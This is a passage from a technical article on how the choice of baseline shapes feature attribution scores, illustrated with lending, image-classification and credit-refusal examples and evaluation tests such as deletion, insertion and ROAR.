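½ [(1)(−3) − (0)(−3)] + ½ [(1)(1) − (0)(1)] = −1

Raising x1 increases the output when x2 is positive and decreases it when x2 is negative. The score for x1 averages one increase and one decrease, and the baseline determines the size of the decrease. If the score is negative, x1's own value and baseline don't explain why.

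Interactions also prevent simple conversion between baselines. In a linear model, we can go from b to x in two stages and add up the scores. This doesn't work in the running example, where going directly from (0,0) to (1,1) gives income 8 points and home ownership 2. Going through (1,0) gives income 6 points in the first stage and home ownership 4 in the second, while going through (0,1) gives income all 10. The Shapley value is the average of these two routes, so the scores for one stage aren't enough to work out the scores for the whole change. A lender that has stored its scores and later wants a different baseline has to run the model again.

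### Averaging doesn't remove the dependence

Using a background sample avoids relying on one case, but the sample is still a choice. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least six points, so that it approves every high earner and rejects every low earner. Our applicant's scores are then:

| Background sample | Income | Home ownership | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved applicants | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
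| Rejected applicants | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10 |
| All applicants | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Her income scores zero when she is compared with other approved applicants, because it is typical of that group. When she is compared with rejected applicants, it scores 8.4 and accounts for most of the difference. The score of 4.2 for the full population is the average of these two scores, because half the applicants fall into each group. Any single baseline gives a score of 0, 8 or 10, none of which is close to 4.2.

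Averaging can also hide scores with opposite signs. If half the people in the background earn $30,000 and half earn $50,000, an applicant earning $40,000 gets +2 from one half and −2 from the other. Her average score is zero, though the model uses income for everyone. An analyst could report the spread of the scores as well as the average, which takes no extra model calls if the analyst computes the scores one background row at a time.

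### Features that match the baseline

A feature whose value equals its baseline always scores zero. Replacing the value with the baseline changes nothing, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every subset S, and every term in the Shapley formula is zero. In integrated gradients, the score is multiplied by (xi − bi), which is zero.

A feature that matches its baseline value scores zero, however much the model depends on it. With a baseline of (1,0), our applicant's income scores zero, although she would lose all 10 points without a high income. The score is correct as a comparison with the baseline applicant, who has the same income, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on income.

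Images of handwritten digits, for example, usually have white strokes on a black background, and the usual baseline is a black image. Every black pixel then scores zero. But a 3 differs from an 8 mainly in having gaps on its left side where the 8 has strokes, so a good model should use the blackness of those gaps as evidence for a 3.

Suppose a model's evidence for a 3 over an 8 is 5 − 5g, where g is the brightness of the gaps, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In an image of a 3, g is 0 and the evidence is 5. With a baseline brightness of b, the gaps score

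−5 · (0 − b) = 5b

The black pixels score 0 with a black baseline, 2.5 with a grey one and 5 with a white one. With the white baseline, however, the strokes of the digit score 0. A grey baseline means both can get nonzero scores, but a plain grey square is unlike any digit in the training data.

This problem also affects pixels that are close to the baseline, but less severely. Suppose a model is linear and has the same coefficient for two pixels, with brightnesses of 10 and 250 out of 255. With a black baseline, the bright pixel's score is 25 times the dark pixel's. With a white baseline, the dark pixel's score is 49 times the bright pixel's, and both scores change sign.

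A blurred copy of the image avoids favouring one colour, but blurring barely changes the pixels in an evenly coloured area, such as a clear sky. Those pixels therefore score close to zero even if the network relies on the sky to recognise an aeroplane.

### Zeros inside a language model

The same problem affects the internal features of language models. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored features from a sparse autoencoder, where about 87% of the feature values are zero. With a baseline of zero, any feature that is inactive in a sentence would score zero, so they used averages as the baseline instead.

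Take the earlier example of a unit that is usually 0 but sometimes 10, with an average of 1. If a linear classifier gives it a weight of 0.5, its scores are:

| Feature in this sentence | Zero baseline | Average baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inactive (0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Active (10) | 5 | 4.5 |

The average baseline lets a feature's absence count as evidence. If a feature detects praise in a film review, a small negative score for a review without praise seems reasonable. The drawback is that many inactive features get small scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear classifier had about 1,400 non-zero weights, so a single sentence could have well over a thousand non-zero scores, most of them for things the sentence doesn't contain.

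They also found that SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of Input×Gradient with the average as its baseline gave identical scores for the linear classifier, as the formula β(x − b) predicts. If those methods give different scores on a linear model, either their baselines differ or the code has an error.

### Where a forecast is most sensitive

An experiment by Higgs and colleagues illustrates the difference between a feature's score and the model's sensitivity to it. They used Lorenz-63, a system of three equations often used to study chaos. Its state has three variables, x, y and z, and traces out a shape with two lobes. They trained a neural network to predict the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect.

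Near the centre of the butterfly, x and y are close to zero, and a small change in either can send the state into the other lobe. The network had learned this, since its gradients were largest there. But Input×Gradient gave x and y little credit there because it multiplies the gradients by values close to zero. Integrated gradients, with the average state as its baseline, also gave all three variables low scores around the centre.

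Higgs and colleagues don't consider low scores near the baseline an error, because a variable close to its average can't move the forecast far from the average forecast. That is reasonable, but a forecaster deciding which measurements to take more carefully would need the gradients, since the attribution scores are lowest where small measurement errors affect the forecast most.

They also compared seven explanation methods at 500 states. They used the Lorenz equations to calculate what each type of method would give if the network had learned the system perfectly. Methods with a built-in reference, such as Input×Gradient, formed one group, and methods with a baseline chosen by the user formed another. (Gradients alone formed a third.)

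In both groups of attribution methods, the signs of the scores matched their own group's calculation 90–100% of the time, but matched the other group's only 65–76% of the time. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86–0.99 with their own group's calculation, excluding one unusual method, and at 0.19–0.33 with the other group's.

These are large differences for explanations of a single network, but we can't attribute them entirely to the baseline. Input×Gradient uses the gradient at one point, while integrated gradients averages it along a path, so the groups would differ even with the same reference. A cleaner test would change only the baseline.

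### Three baselines on photographs

In a 2020 analysis on images, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee argued that different baselines represent different ideas of what it means for a feature to be missing (cited in *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026). This was a reason to use a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed only the baseline for three methods. These were integrated gradients, a guided version that first changes the pixels with small gradients, and their own spectral version, which adds the broad structure of an image before its fine details. They used the methods to explain the predictions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on 500 photographs from ImageNet.

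They rated the explanations with a measure called DiffID. It adds pixels in order of their scores and records the network's confidence, then does the same while removing pixels, and takes the difference between the two results. Higher is better:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Guided version | Spectral version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
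| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients scored nearly twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a black one. It was clearly the worst of the three methods with the black baseline, but with the blurred one it beat the guided version and came within 0.01 of the spectral version. When the baseline was the average colour, the guided version had a small lead over the other two methods.

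Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is less sensitive to the baseline, and the table supports this on one network. It also suggests that comparisons between methods can credit a method for improvements that come from its baseline. In their main benchmark on the same network, integrated gradients scored 0.159 with a black baseline, while a method that starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it scored 0.312. Most of this improvement may come from the starting point rather than the gradual sharpening, because ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.304 when it also started from a blurred image.

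A test that removes pixels has to fill them in somehow, and the way it does so might favour one kind of baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek found that the gradual-sharpening method scored best on their own insertion and deletion tests, which hid pixels by blurring them, and they suspect it was helped by using blur as the tests did. A blurred baseline could benefit in the same way from any test that blurs the pixels it removes.

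### Twelve baselines on two networks

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried a wider range of twelve baselines on two image networks, ResNet101 and a transformer called EVA-02. Five were plain colours. The others included random noise, a blurred copy of the image and several scrambled versions of it.

The plain colours gave similar results. On measures of how well the scores identify the pixels that affect the output, all five were within 0.7% of their average on EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101. The other baselines had larger effects, which depended on the network. Here is how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with the object in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1:

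| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| White | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Average colour | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Rearranged blocks of the image | 0.027 | 0.137 |

Gaussian noise cut the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and barely changed it on ResNet101. Uniform noise was the best of the twelve baselines on ResNet101 but reduced the overlap by 31% on EVA-02. Myana and colleagues also measured how much the explanation changed after a small change to the image. On ResNet101, a random plain colour made explanations about 80 times less stable, by one measure, than a black baseline did, but on EVA-02 it made them slightly more stable. A baseline that worked well on one network therefore can't be assumed to work on another.

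Kim and colleagues found that integrated gradients did much better with the average colour than with black. Myana and colleagues found only small differences between plain colours, but they tested their own method, which shares out the output differently. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, as integrated gradients does, but divides each change in output among the pixels according to their squared gradients. It never multiplies by (xi − bi), so a black pixel can get a high score even with a black baseline. Its stability across plain colours is therefore weak evidence about integrated gradients or Baseline Shapley, where a pixel that matches the baseline must score zero.

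Most of these measures also do not capture the most direct effect of a new baseline, a change in the total of the scores. The tests that add or remove pixels use only the order of the scores, and the overlap measure rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. If a new baseline halved every score, the tests and the overlap measure would give the same results as before. That is acceptable for finding which part of a photograph mattered most. But a loan applicant would see the sizes and signs of the scores, and these measures could miss most of what had changed.

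Myana and colleagues argue that their comparisons with other methods still hold because all the methods shared one baseline. Sharing a baseline makes a comparison fairer, but a different shared baseline could change which method performs best. Kim and colleagues compared three methods on each of three shared baselines, and the order of the methods was different each time.

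## Whether one baseline can be justified over another

Some researchers see the baseline's influence on the scores as a defect and look for a neutral baseline that would remove that influence. Others think the scores should change with the baseline, because scores computed from different baselines answer different questions about the same output.

### The search for a neutral input

A neutral baseline would carry no information, so the attribution scores would describe only the input being explained. A black image seems neutral because it shows nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues also advised checking that the network's output for the baseline is close to zero.

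Tabular data has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender scores 0 if the data record men as 0 and −10 if they record men as 1, although the model's output for him is the same. A baseline of averages gives the same score under both codings, but the average gender describes a person half male and half female. Chen and colleagues conclude that a neutral baseline may not exist.

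Another approach defines a neutral baseline by the model's output. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) uses an input on the decision boundary, where the classifier's output favours neither class. In a test for Alzheimer's disease, brain measurements that push the output towards "healthy" should then score positive, and those that push it towards disease negative. In a similar proposal from 2020 by Izzo and co-authors, decision-makers name the output at which their decision would change, and the analyst finds a baseline that produces it.

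This fixes the total of the scores but not how to divide it. Take the earlier linear model, with 0.2 points per thousand dollars of income and one point per year in the current job. An applicant with $40,000 and six years gets 14 points. If the lender approves applicants at 12 points, all of these baselines are neutral:

| Neutral baseline | Income | Time in job | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
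| $50,000 and 2 years | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| $30,000 and 6 years | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $20,000 and 8 years | 4 | −2 | 2 |

We could choose the neutral baseline closest to the applicant, but the closest one depends on the units. In a linear model, it gives feature i this share of the total:

βi² / Σ βj²

When income is measured in thousands of dollars, the coefficients are 0.2 for income and 1 for time in the job, so income scores 0.08 and time in the job scores 1.92. When income is measured in tens of thousands, its coefficient is 2, and the scores become 1.6 and 0.4. Standardising the features would remove this dependence on units, but the scores would then depend on the population used to standardise the features.

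An undecided output, such as a 50% risk of default, also differs from an uninformed one. If 5% of borrowers default, someone who knows nothing about an applicant should predict a 5% risk, and would need strong evidence against the applicant to predict 50%.

Martino and Tschiatschek apply the idea to networks that sort images into many classes. Their method gradually changes a photograph to bring the network's probabilities closer to equal, adding up the gradients along the way. Nobody has to choose a reference image, but the method still ends at one. The scores account for the difference between that image and the original, even if the probabilities never become equal. They accept that other targets, such as a tie between two classes, may suit other purposes. A tie helps explain why the network gave one class a higher probability than the other, but it is no longer neutral among all the classes.

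### Learning a baseline, or averaging over many

Ren and co-authors learn baseline values from the model. They split each output into pieces that each appear only when a particular set of features is present. They argue that badly chosen baseline values create pieces that don't reflect what the model has learned, so they look for values that give a simpler set.

We can try a simplified version on f = 6·x1 + 4·x1·x2 by counting the non-zero pieces. There are at most three: one for income, one for home ownership and one for the two together. For a single applicant the simplest baseline is always the applicant herself, which leaves no pieces at all, so the baseline has to serve the whole population. The average counts are:

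| Baseline | Average number of pieces |
| --- | --- |
| Low income, no home | 0.9 |
| High income, no home | 1.1 |
| Low income, owns a home | 0.6 |
| High income, owns a home | 1.4 |

The winning baseline is a home owner with a low income, a combination that only one applicant in ten has. It gives our applicant 10 points for income and none for her home. This may be the simplest description of the model, but it's hard to see why it would be the most neutral.

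Expected gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many:

EGi = E[ (xi − bi) · ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xi ]

The average is over baselines b drawn from the data and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For our applicant this gives 4.2 and 1.2, the same as marginal averaging, because integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on this model.

Averaging assumes that the sample contains the right cases in the right proportions. Suppose an advertising campaign doubles the number of applicants, and all the new ones have a low income and no home. Our applicant's scores rise to 6.1 and 1.6, although neither she nor the model has changed.

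Sometimes the field of study offers a sensible sample to use as the baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics by Bardhan and co-authors, who averaged over background events and got more meaningful scores than with a baseline of zeros. That comparison suits physicists, who want to know what distinguishes a signal from the background.

### Why this output rather than that one

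A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this output rather than that one?" If we choose a high earner without a home as the baseline, for example, we are asking why our applicant got 10 points rather than 6.

*The Explanation Game*, by Merrick and Taly, connects this view to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. Kahneman and Miller argued that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind. For example, when a man gives a hitchhiker a ride and is robbed, people expect him to feel more regret if he almost never picks up hitchhikers than if he often does, presumably because it is easier to imagine a man who rarely stops driving past.

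If different events make people think of different alternatives, we shouldn't expect one baseline to suit every explanation. Merrick and Taly have the analyst choose a reference group that fits the question, such as approved applicants when explaining why a lender refused someone. They also suggest grouping references that produce similar attribution scores, which can reveal opposite scores that an overall average would hide.

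Norm theory describes which comparisons people find natural, but those comparisons needn't be useful. A refused applicant might compare herself with a much richer neighbour whose income she has no hope of matching.

CF-SHAP, a 2022 method by Albini and co-authors, uses a background of similar cases that received the opposite outcome, so that its explanations could help someone get a different decision. Suppose a home owner with a low income applies to our lender, which requires six points. Compared with all approved applicants, she scores −9.6 for income and +0.4 for her home. Compared with the most similar approved applicant, a home owner with a high income, she scores −10 and 0. The second explanation is simpler and identifies the one thing that would have to change. However, the method needs a measure of similarity, and the nearest approved applicant may still have an income she can't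 reach.

Xu and colleagues compare two real cases directly, an idea they borrowed from property valuation, where people start with the price of a comparable house and adjust for the differences. In one of their examples, marginal averaging took $183,000 off a house's predicted price because its quality grade was 6, but readers couldn't see which grade it was being compared with. Readers can see both grades when the comparison is between two specific houses.

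Swapping the explained input and the baseline reverses the sign of every Baseline Shapley score. The method changes one into the other a feature at a time and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. Reversing an order passes through the same inputs in the opposite direction, so each feature's contribution keeps its size but changes sign.

Similar pairs also share many values, which reduces the number of unrealistic inputs. But if we only compare houses of the same size, size never gets any credit.

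### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders face this choice every time they use a scoring model to turn someone down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, they must give applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Following the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation in good faith protects a lender from civil liability.

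*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) summarises the parts about choosing reasons. The commentary doesn't require any single method, but it gives two examples. A lender can select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for

- applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or
- all applicants.

The reasons a lender gives must relate only to factors the system actually scored, so a lender couldn't list an unused feature just because conditional averaging gave it a nonzero attribution. The lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

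For a scorecard that adds up points, these two examples are equivalent to marginal averaging with different background samples. The applicant's shortfall on a factor is her marginal score for that factor with the sign reversed.

Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and has held her job for three years. The linear model gives her 8 points for income and 3 for time in the job, and the passing score is 14. Her shortfalls depend on the comparison group:

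| Comparison group | Group's average points: income, job | Income shortfall | Job shortfall | Leading reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely approved | 9, 6 | 1 | 3 | Time in job |
| All approved | 11, 8 | 3 | 5 | Time in job |
| All applicants | 11, 5 | 3 | 2 | Income |

The lender could give either reason first and be correct for the comparison it made. With only two factors, it could list both in the letter. With dozens of factors and room for only a few reasons, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons the applicant saw. She could reach the passing score by earning another $15,000 or by staying in her job for three more years, but she would not learn this from either comparison.

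Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, report a similar reversal in simulated credit records. A declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had barely passed, the delinquency contributed most to the lower score. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with barely passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

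This case shows a risk of matching references closely to the applicant. If every reference shares the applicant's worst feature, that feature scores zero and is left out of the letter. A lender that chose references with the same delinquency record as the applicant might then omit a principal reason for the refusal, which the commentary forbids.

Sudjianto and Burakov also replace credit balance, limit and utilisation together. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one would create an impossible record.

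*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies Baseline Shapley with a single artificial reference, which takes the 75th percentile of each predictor. For one declined applicant, the length of her credit history accounted for almost 60% of the gap between the model's output for her and for the reference, and the number of recent credit inquiries for about 31%.

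The result is easy to put in a letter, but the reference may not resemble any real applicant. If ten predictors were unrelated, only about one applicant in a million would be at or above the 75th percentile on all of them. The reference might also score well above the passing score, unlike the barely approved applicants in the commentary's first example.

### Reporting the baseline

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is a fault only when the researcher doesn't state the baseline or claims that baseline-dependent scores are canonical. Otherwise, they say, the scores are supposed to change when the baseline does.

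This is a good way to settle a disagreement between two analysts who disclosed different baselines, but disclosing a baseline doesn't make it suitable. A lender could openly compare every refused applicant with millionaires, and nearly every refusal letter would then list income as the main reason. Sarpong and Commey seem to accept that some baselines are worse than others, since they also call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images.

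They propose a checklist of ten items to report:

- The question: the model and the exact output, the features and how the analyst grouped and displayed them, and the baseline.
- The method: the value function, the path or sampling design, the axioms it satisfies, and any approximation error and random seeds.
- The evidence: basic checks that the scores depend on the model, measures of accuracy and stability, and known weaknesses that apply.

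Attributions also depend on exactly which output is explained, which is easy to overlook. If we explain our lender's yes/no decision instead of its points, home ownership scores zero with every baseline, because the decision depends only on whether income is high. A subtler problem with credit models is that analysts can average either probabilities or log odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example where the log odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log odds are 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result to log odds gives 1.05.

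For our applicant, a short note could cover the most important items: "These scores explain her points, not the decision. With marginal averaging over all refused applicants, income scores 8.4 and home ownership scores 1.6."

### The impossibility theorem

Even with a full report, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a score. Many people assume that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a zero score means changing the feature would have no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for methods with two properties:

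- Completeness: the efficiency axiom under another name.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Baseline Shapley, marginal averaging and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional averaging generally lacks the second property when features are related, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that isn't evidence that its scores would support these inferences.

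The theorem also requires that some of the baselines lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as reasonably large neural networks are.

One feature is enough to see why the inference fails. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, the baseline is $20,000, and she wants to know what would happen if her income moved between $35,000 and $45,000. Here are two possible models, with straight lines between the points:

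| Income | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| $35,000 | 7 | 9 |
| $40,000 | 8 | 8 |
| $45,000 | 9 | 7 |

By completeness, income scores 8 − 4 = 4 in both models, but a raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. If both models gave 12 points at $20,000, both scores would be −4, and she still couldn't tell the models apart. By linearity, the same construction works when there are other features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

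Suppose a rule for reading scores recognises every rising model at least 90% of the time. The theorem implies that the rule will also mistake some falling models for rising ones about 90% of the time or more, so its guarantee is no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models that the rule gets wrong. It also does not prove that attribution methods must disagree with one another, as Sarpong and Commey suggest.

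*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the theorem as unsurprising, on the grounds that a linear explanation can't capture a very complex model. It claims a stronger impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. The dismissal seems unfair, since models A and B are simple.

### Whether a better baseline escapes the theorem

The theorem holds for every baseline outside the range, so replacing one distant baseline with another doesn't help. Averaging over baselines doesn't help either, because the theorem applies if even one background row is outside the range.

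Moving the baseline closer to the explained input can still reduce errors in practice. Take models of the form f(x) = a·x² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the input x = 1. The slope there is 2a − 1. If the baselines average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score is

(a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

The score and the slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. With a single baseline at 0.8, the score is

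(a − 1) − (0.64a − 0.8) = 0.36a − 0.2

Now the signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.56, or 2% of the time. (Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for models like these between 25% and 50%, which seems to assume that the baselines average about zero.)

The theorem does not apply at all to a baseline inside the range that differs from the explained input in only one feature. That feature's score is then the exact effect of changing it to its baseline value. But we could learn the same thing by running the model on the changed input, without an attribution method.

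The theorem also doesn't invalidate contrastive explanations if readers take them literally. Under both models above, the applicant gets four more points than she would with an income of $20,000, and her score correctly reflects this. But it is a mistake to use that comparison to predict the effect of a raise.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested these inferences on eight datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, using changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which was the average for the tabular data, than with every feature set to its minimum, but results with both baselines were often close to guessing.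 Simpler methods that depend only on the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The test of direction put the average baseline at a disadvantage because it treated a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would help. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, someone with a below-average income gets a negative score for it. This error disappears when the baseline is the minimum, because nobody can be below it, and that may explain part of the difference between the two baselines. Dividing each score by (xi − bi) would have made the test fairer.

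For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Their formula implies that five random tries would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Checking ten features together takes roughly 20,000 tries.

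## Tests of attributions that must also remove features

Many researchers compare attribution methods by experiment instead of arguing about definitions. They usually reason that if a method has found the features that matter, removing them should quickly change the model's output. But whoever runs the test must also choose how to remove a feature, and the methods being compared differ in how they make that same choice.

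### Insertion and deletion tests

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Remove the top feature, run the model and record its output.
3. Remove the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Add up or average the recorded outputs.

A low total is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in order of importance, so a high total is good. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) calls these the most popular tests of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what the model does.

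We can try a deletion test on the earlier linear model, which awards 0.2 points per thousand dollars of income and one point per year in the current job. An applicant with $40,000 and six years gets 14 points. A baseline of $30,000 and five years ranks income first, while a baseline of $35,000 and two years ranks time in the job first. The test also needs values for the removed features, and here are the outputs if it borrows either baseline:

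| Values used by the test | Income removed first | Time in job removed first | Better ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 and 5 years | 12, then 11 | 13, then 11 | Income first |
| $35,000 and 2 years | 13, then 9 | 10, then 9 | Time in job first |

Each version of the test prefers the ranking that came from its own baseline. This always happens in a linear model. Replacing a feature lowers the output by w(x − b), which is its Baseline Shapley score φ. If we remove a feature in position k, the drop affects the output at that step and every later one, or d − k + 1 outputs in all. The total is therefore

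d·f(x) − Σk (d − k + 1)·φ(k)

where φ(k) is the score of the feature in position k. The total is smallest when the largest scores have the largest multipliers, so no ranking can beat the one computed with the test's own baseline.

### The test on 100 digits

Covert and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same thing can happen with a neural network. They explained a digit classifier's loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, on 100 handwritten digits. Removing important pixels should increase the loss, so here a higher deletion score is better. They ran the test with three ways of handling removed pixels: filling them with zeros, using a surrogate of the classifier, and using a new model trained on the labels with some inputs missing. These are the deletion scores for explanations based on Shapley values:

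| How the explanation removes pixels | Test fills with zeros | Test uses a surrogate | Test uses a model trained with missing inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Marginal averaging | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

Zero-filling beat the surrogate by more than two to one when the test also replaced removed features with zeros, but lost by more than six to one when the test used a surrogate. Either method could therefore have looked clearly better to someone who ran only one of these tests.

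An attribution method has an advantage when it removes features the same way the test does, but it doesn't always score best. In the insertion test with zeros, where lower is better, marginal averaging scored 0.125 and zero-filling scored 0.134. The surrogate was still much worse, at 0.347.

The test in the last column is less circular, because none of the explanations used the test's model. But that model learned from the labels and was not trained to imitate the classifier, so Covert and colleagues say the test measures how much information the chosen pixels contain rather than how faithful the explanation is to the classifier. The test's results are close to those in the surrogate column because both models approximate conditional averages.

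Suppose the lender's data contain an exact copy of income, and its model uses only the original. A model trained with missing inputs can recover income from either column, so the test would give the same result whichever column we removed first. An explanation that credited the unused copy would therefore do as well as one that credited the original. Running the lender's own model with a reference value in place of the original would distinguish the two explanations.

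This kind of test works well when the goal is to find informative features, as when a laboratory is choosing which genes to measure. Covert and colleagues also ranked 100 genes by how informative they were about breast cancer subtypes, using data from 510 patients. They trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to 20, and averaged the losses. Shapley values from a surrogate did best overall.

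### Eleven ways to hide a pixel

Picard and colleagues studied the problem on larger networks. They explained a ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet photographs with more than 15 attribution methods, then ran insertion and deletion tests with up to 11 ways of replacing pixels. The replacements included plain colours, added noise, local averages, shuffled patches and versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies.

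The deletion rankings changed a lot with the replacement used for removed features. The insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50 and slightly less so on a vision transformer, which might suggest using insertion without worrying about the replacement.

An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. They measured this distance by comparing the network's internal representation of each image with those of training images. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal again. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data, because that test starts from a real photograph.

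The DiffID measure subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which is meant to cancel some of these effects. Picard and colleagues tested a measure of this type with ten replacements and found that its rankings still depended on which replacement was used.

They also prove that the best method can change even for a linear model. If the test replaces removed features with zeros, the best ranking orders features by coefficient times value, as Input×Gradient does. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best ranking depends only on the coefficients. The proof puts the largest coefficients first in the second case, which seems backwards. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a coefficient of 2 raises the output by 1 on average, and a low total requires removing such features last. The main conclusion still holds after this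 correction, since the two tests have different best rankings.

### A blank image for each network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing strange images. None of the usual replacements did both, and those that removed more information tended to move the image further from the training data. For most of the replacements, the network also confidently recognised objects in images made entirely of that replacement, so a picture that looks empty to a person can contain evidence for a class.

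Filling the gap with realistic content also causes a problem, because it can restore the feature the test was meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A deletion test should remove the snow first, but a program that fills in plausible pixels will replace it with more snow. The network's output will hardly change, so the test will wrongly penalise an explanation that identified the snow.

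To fix this, they compute a blank image for each network by searching for one that brings all the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. If the search succeeds, the output depends only on the constants in the final layer. The resulting images look quite different across networks.

This image offered a better trade-off than the standard replacements, but Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better trade-off also isn't evidence that the test ranks attribution methods correctly. The blank image is still a baseline, so by the argument above, a test that used it on a linear model would favour attributions computed with the same image.

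### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that avoids running a network on images it wasn't trained for. (This is Sara Hooker's group, not the one that studied shuffled columns.) Their test is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
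2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests the removed pixels contained information the new network couldn't find elsewhere.

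The test takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections at five removal levels, and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 networks.

The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. So most of the drop in accuracy in a deletion test without retraining came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

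Surprisingly, removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, plain gradients or guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. An edge detector that did not use the network did as well as these methods or better. Only the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad families of methods clearly beat random removal. Both compute scores for several noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

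In another ROAR test, reported in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients didn't reduce accuracy until 70% of all pixels were gone.

### What the new network can still use

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one being explained. If accuracy falls, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, either the removed pixels were unimportant or the remaining pixels contained the same information.

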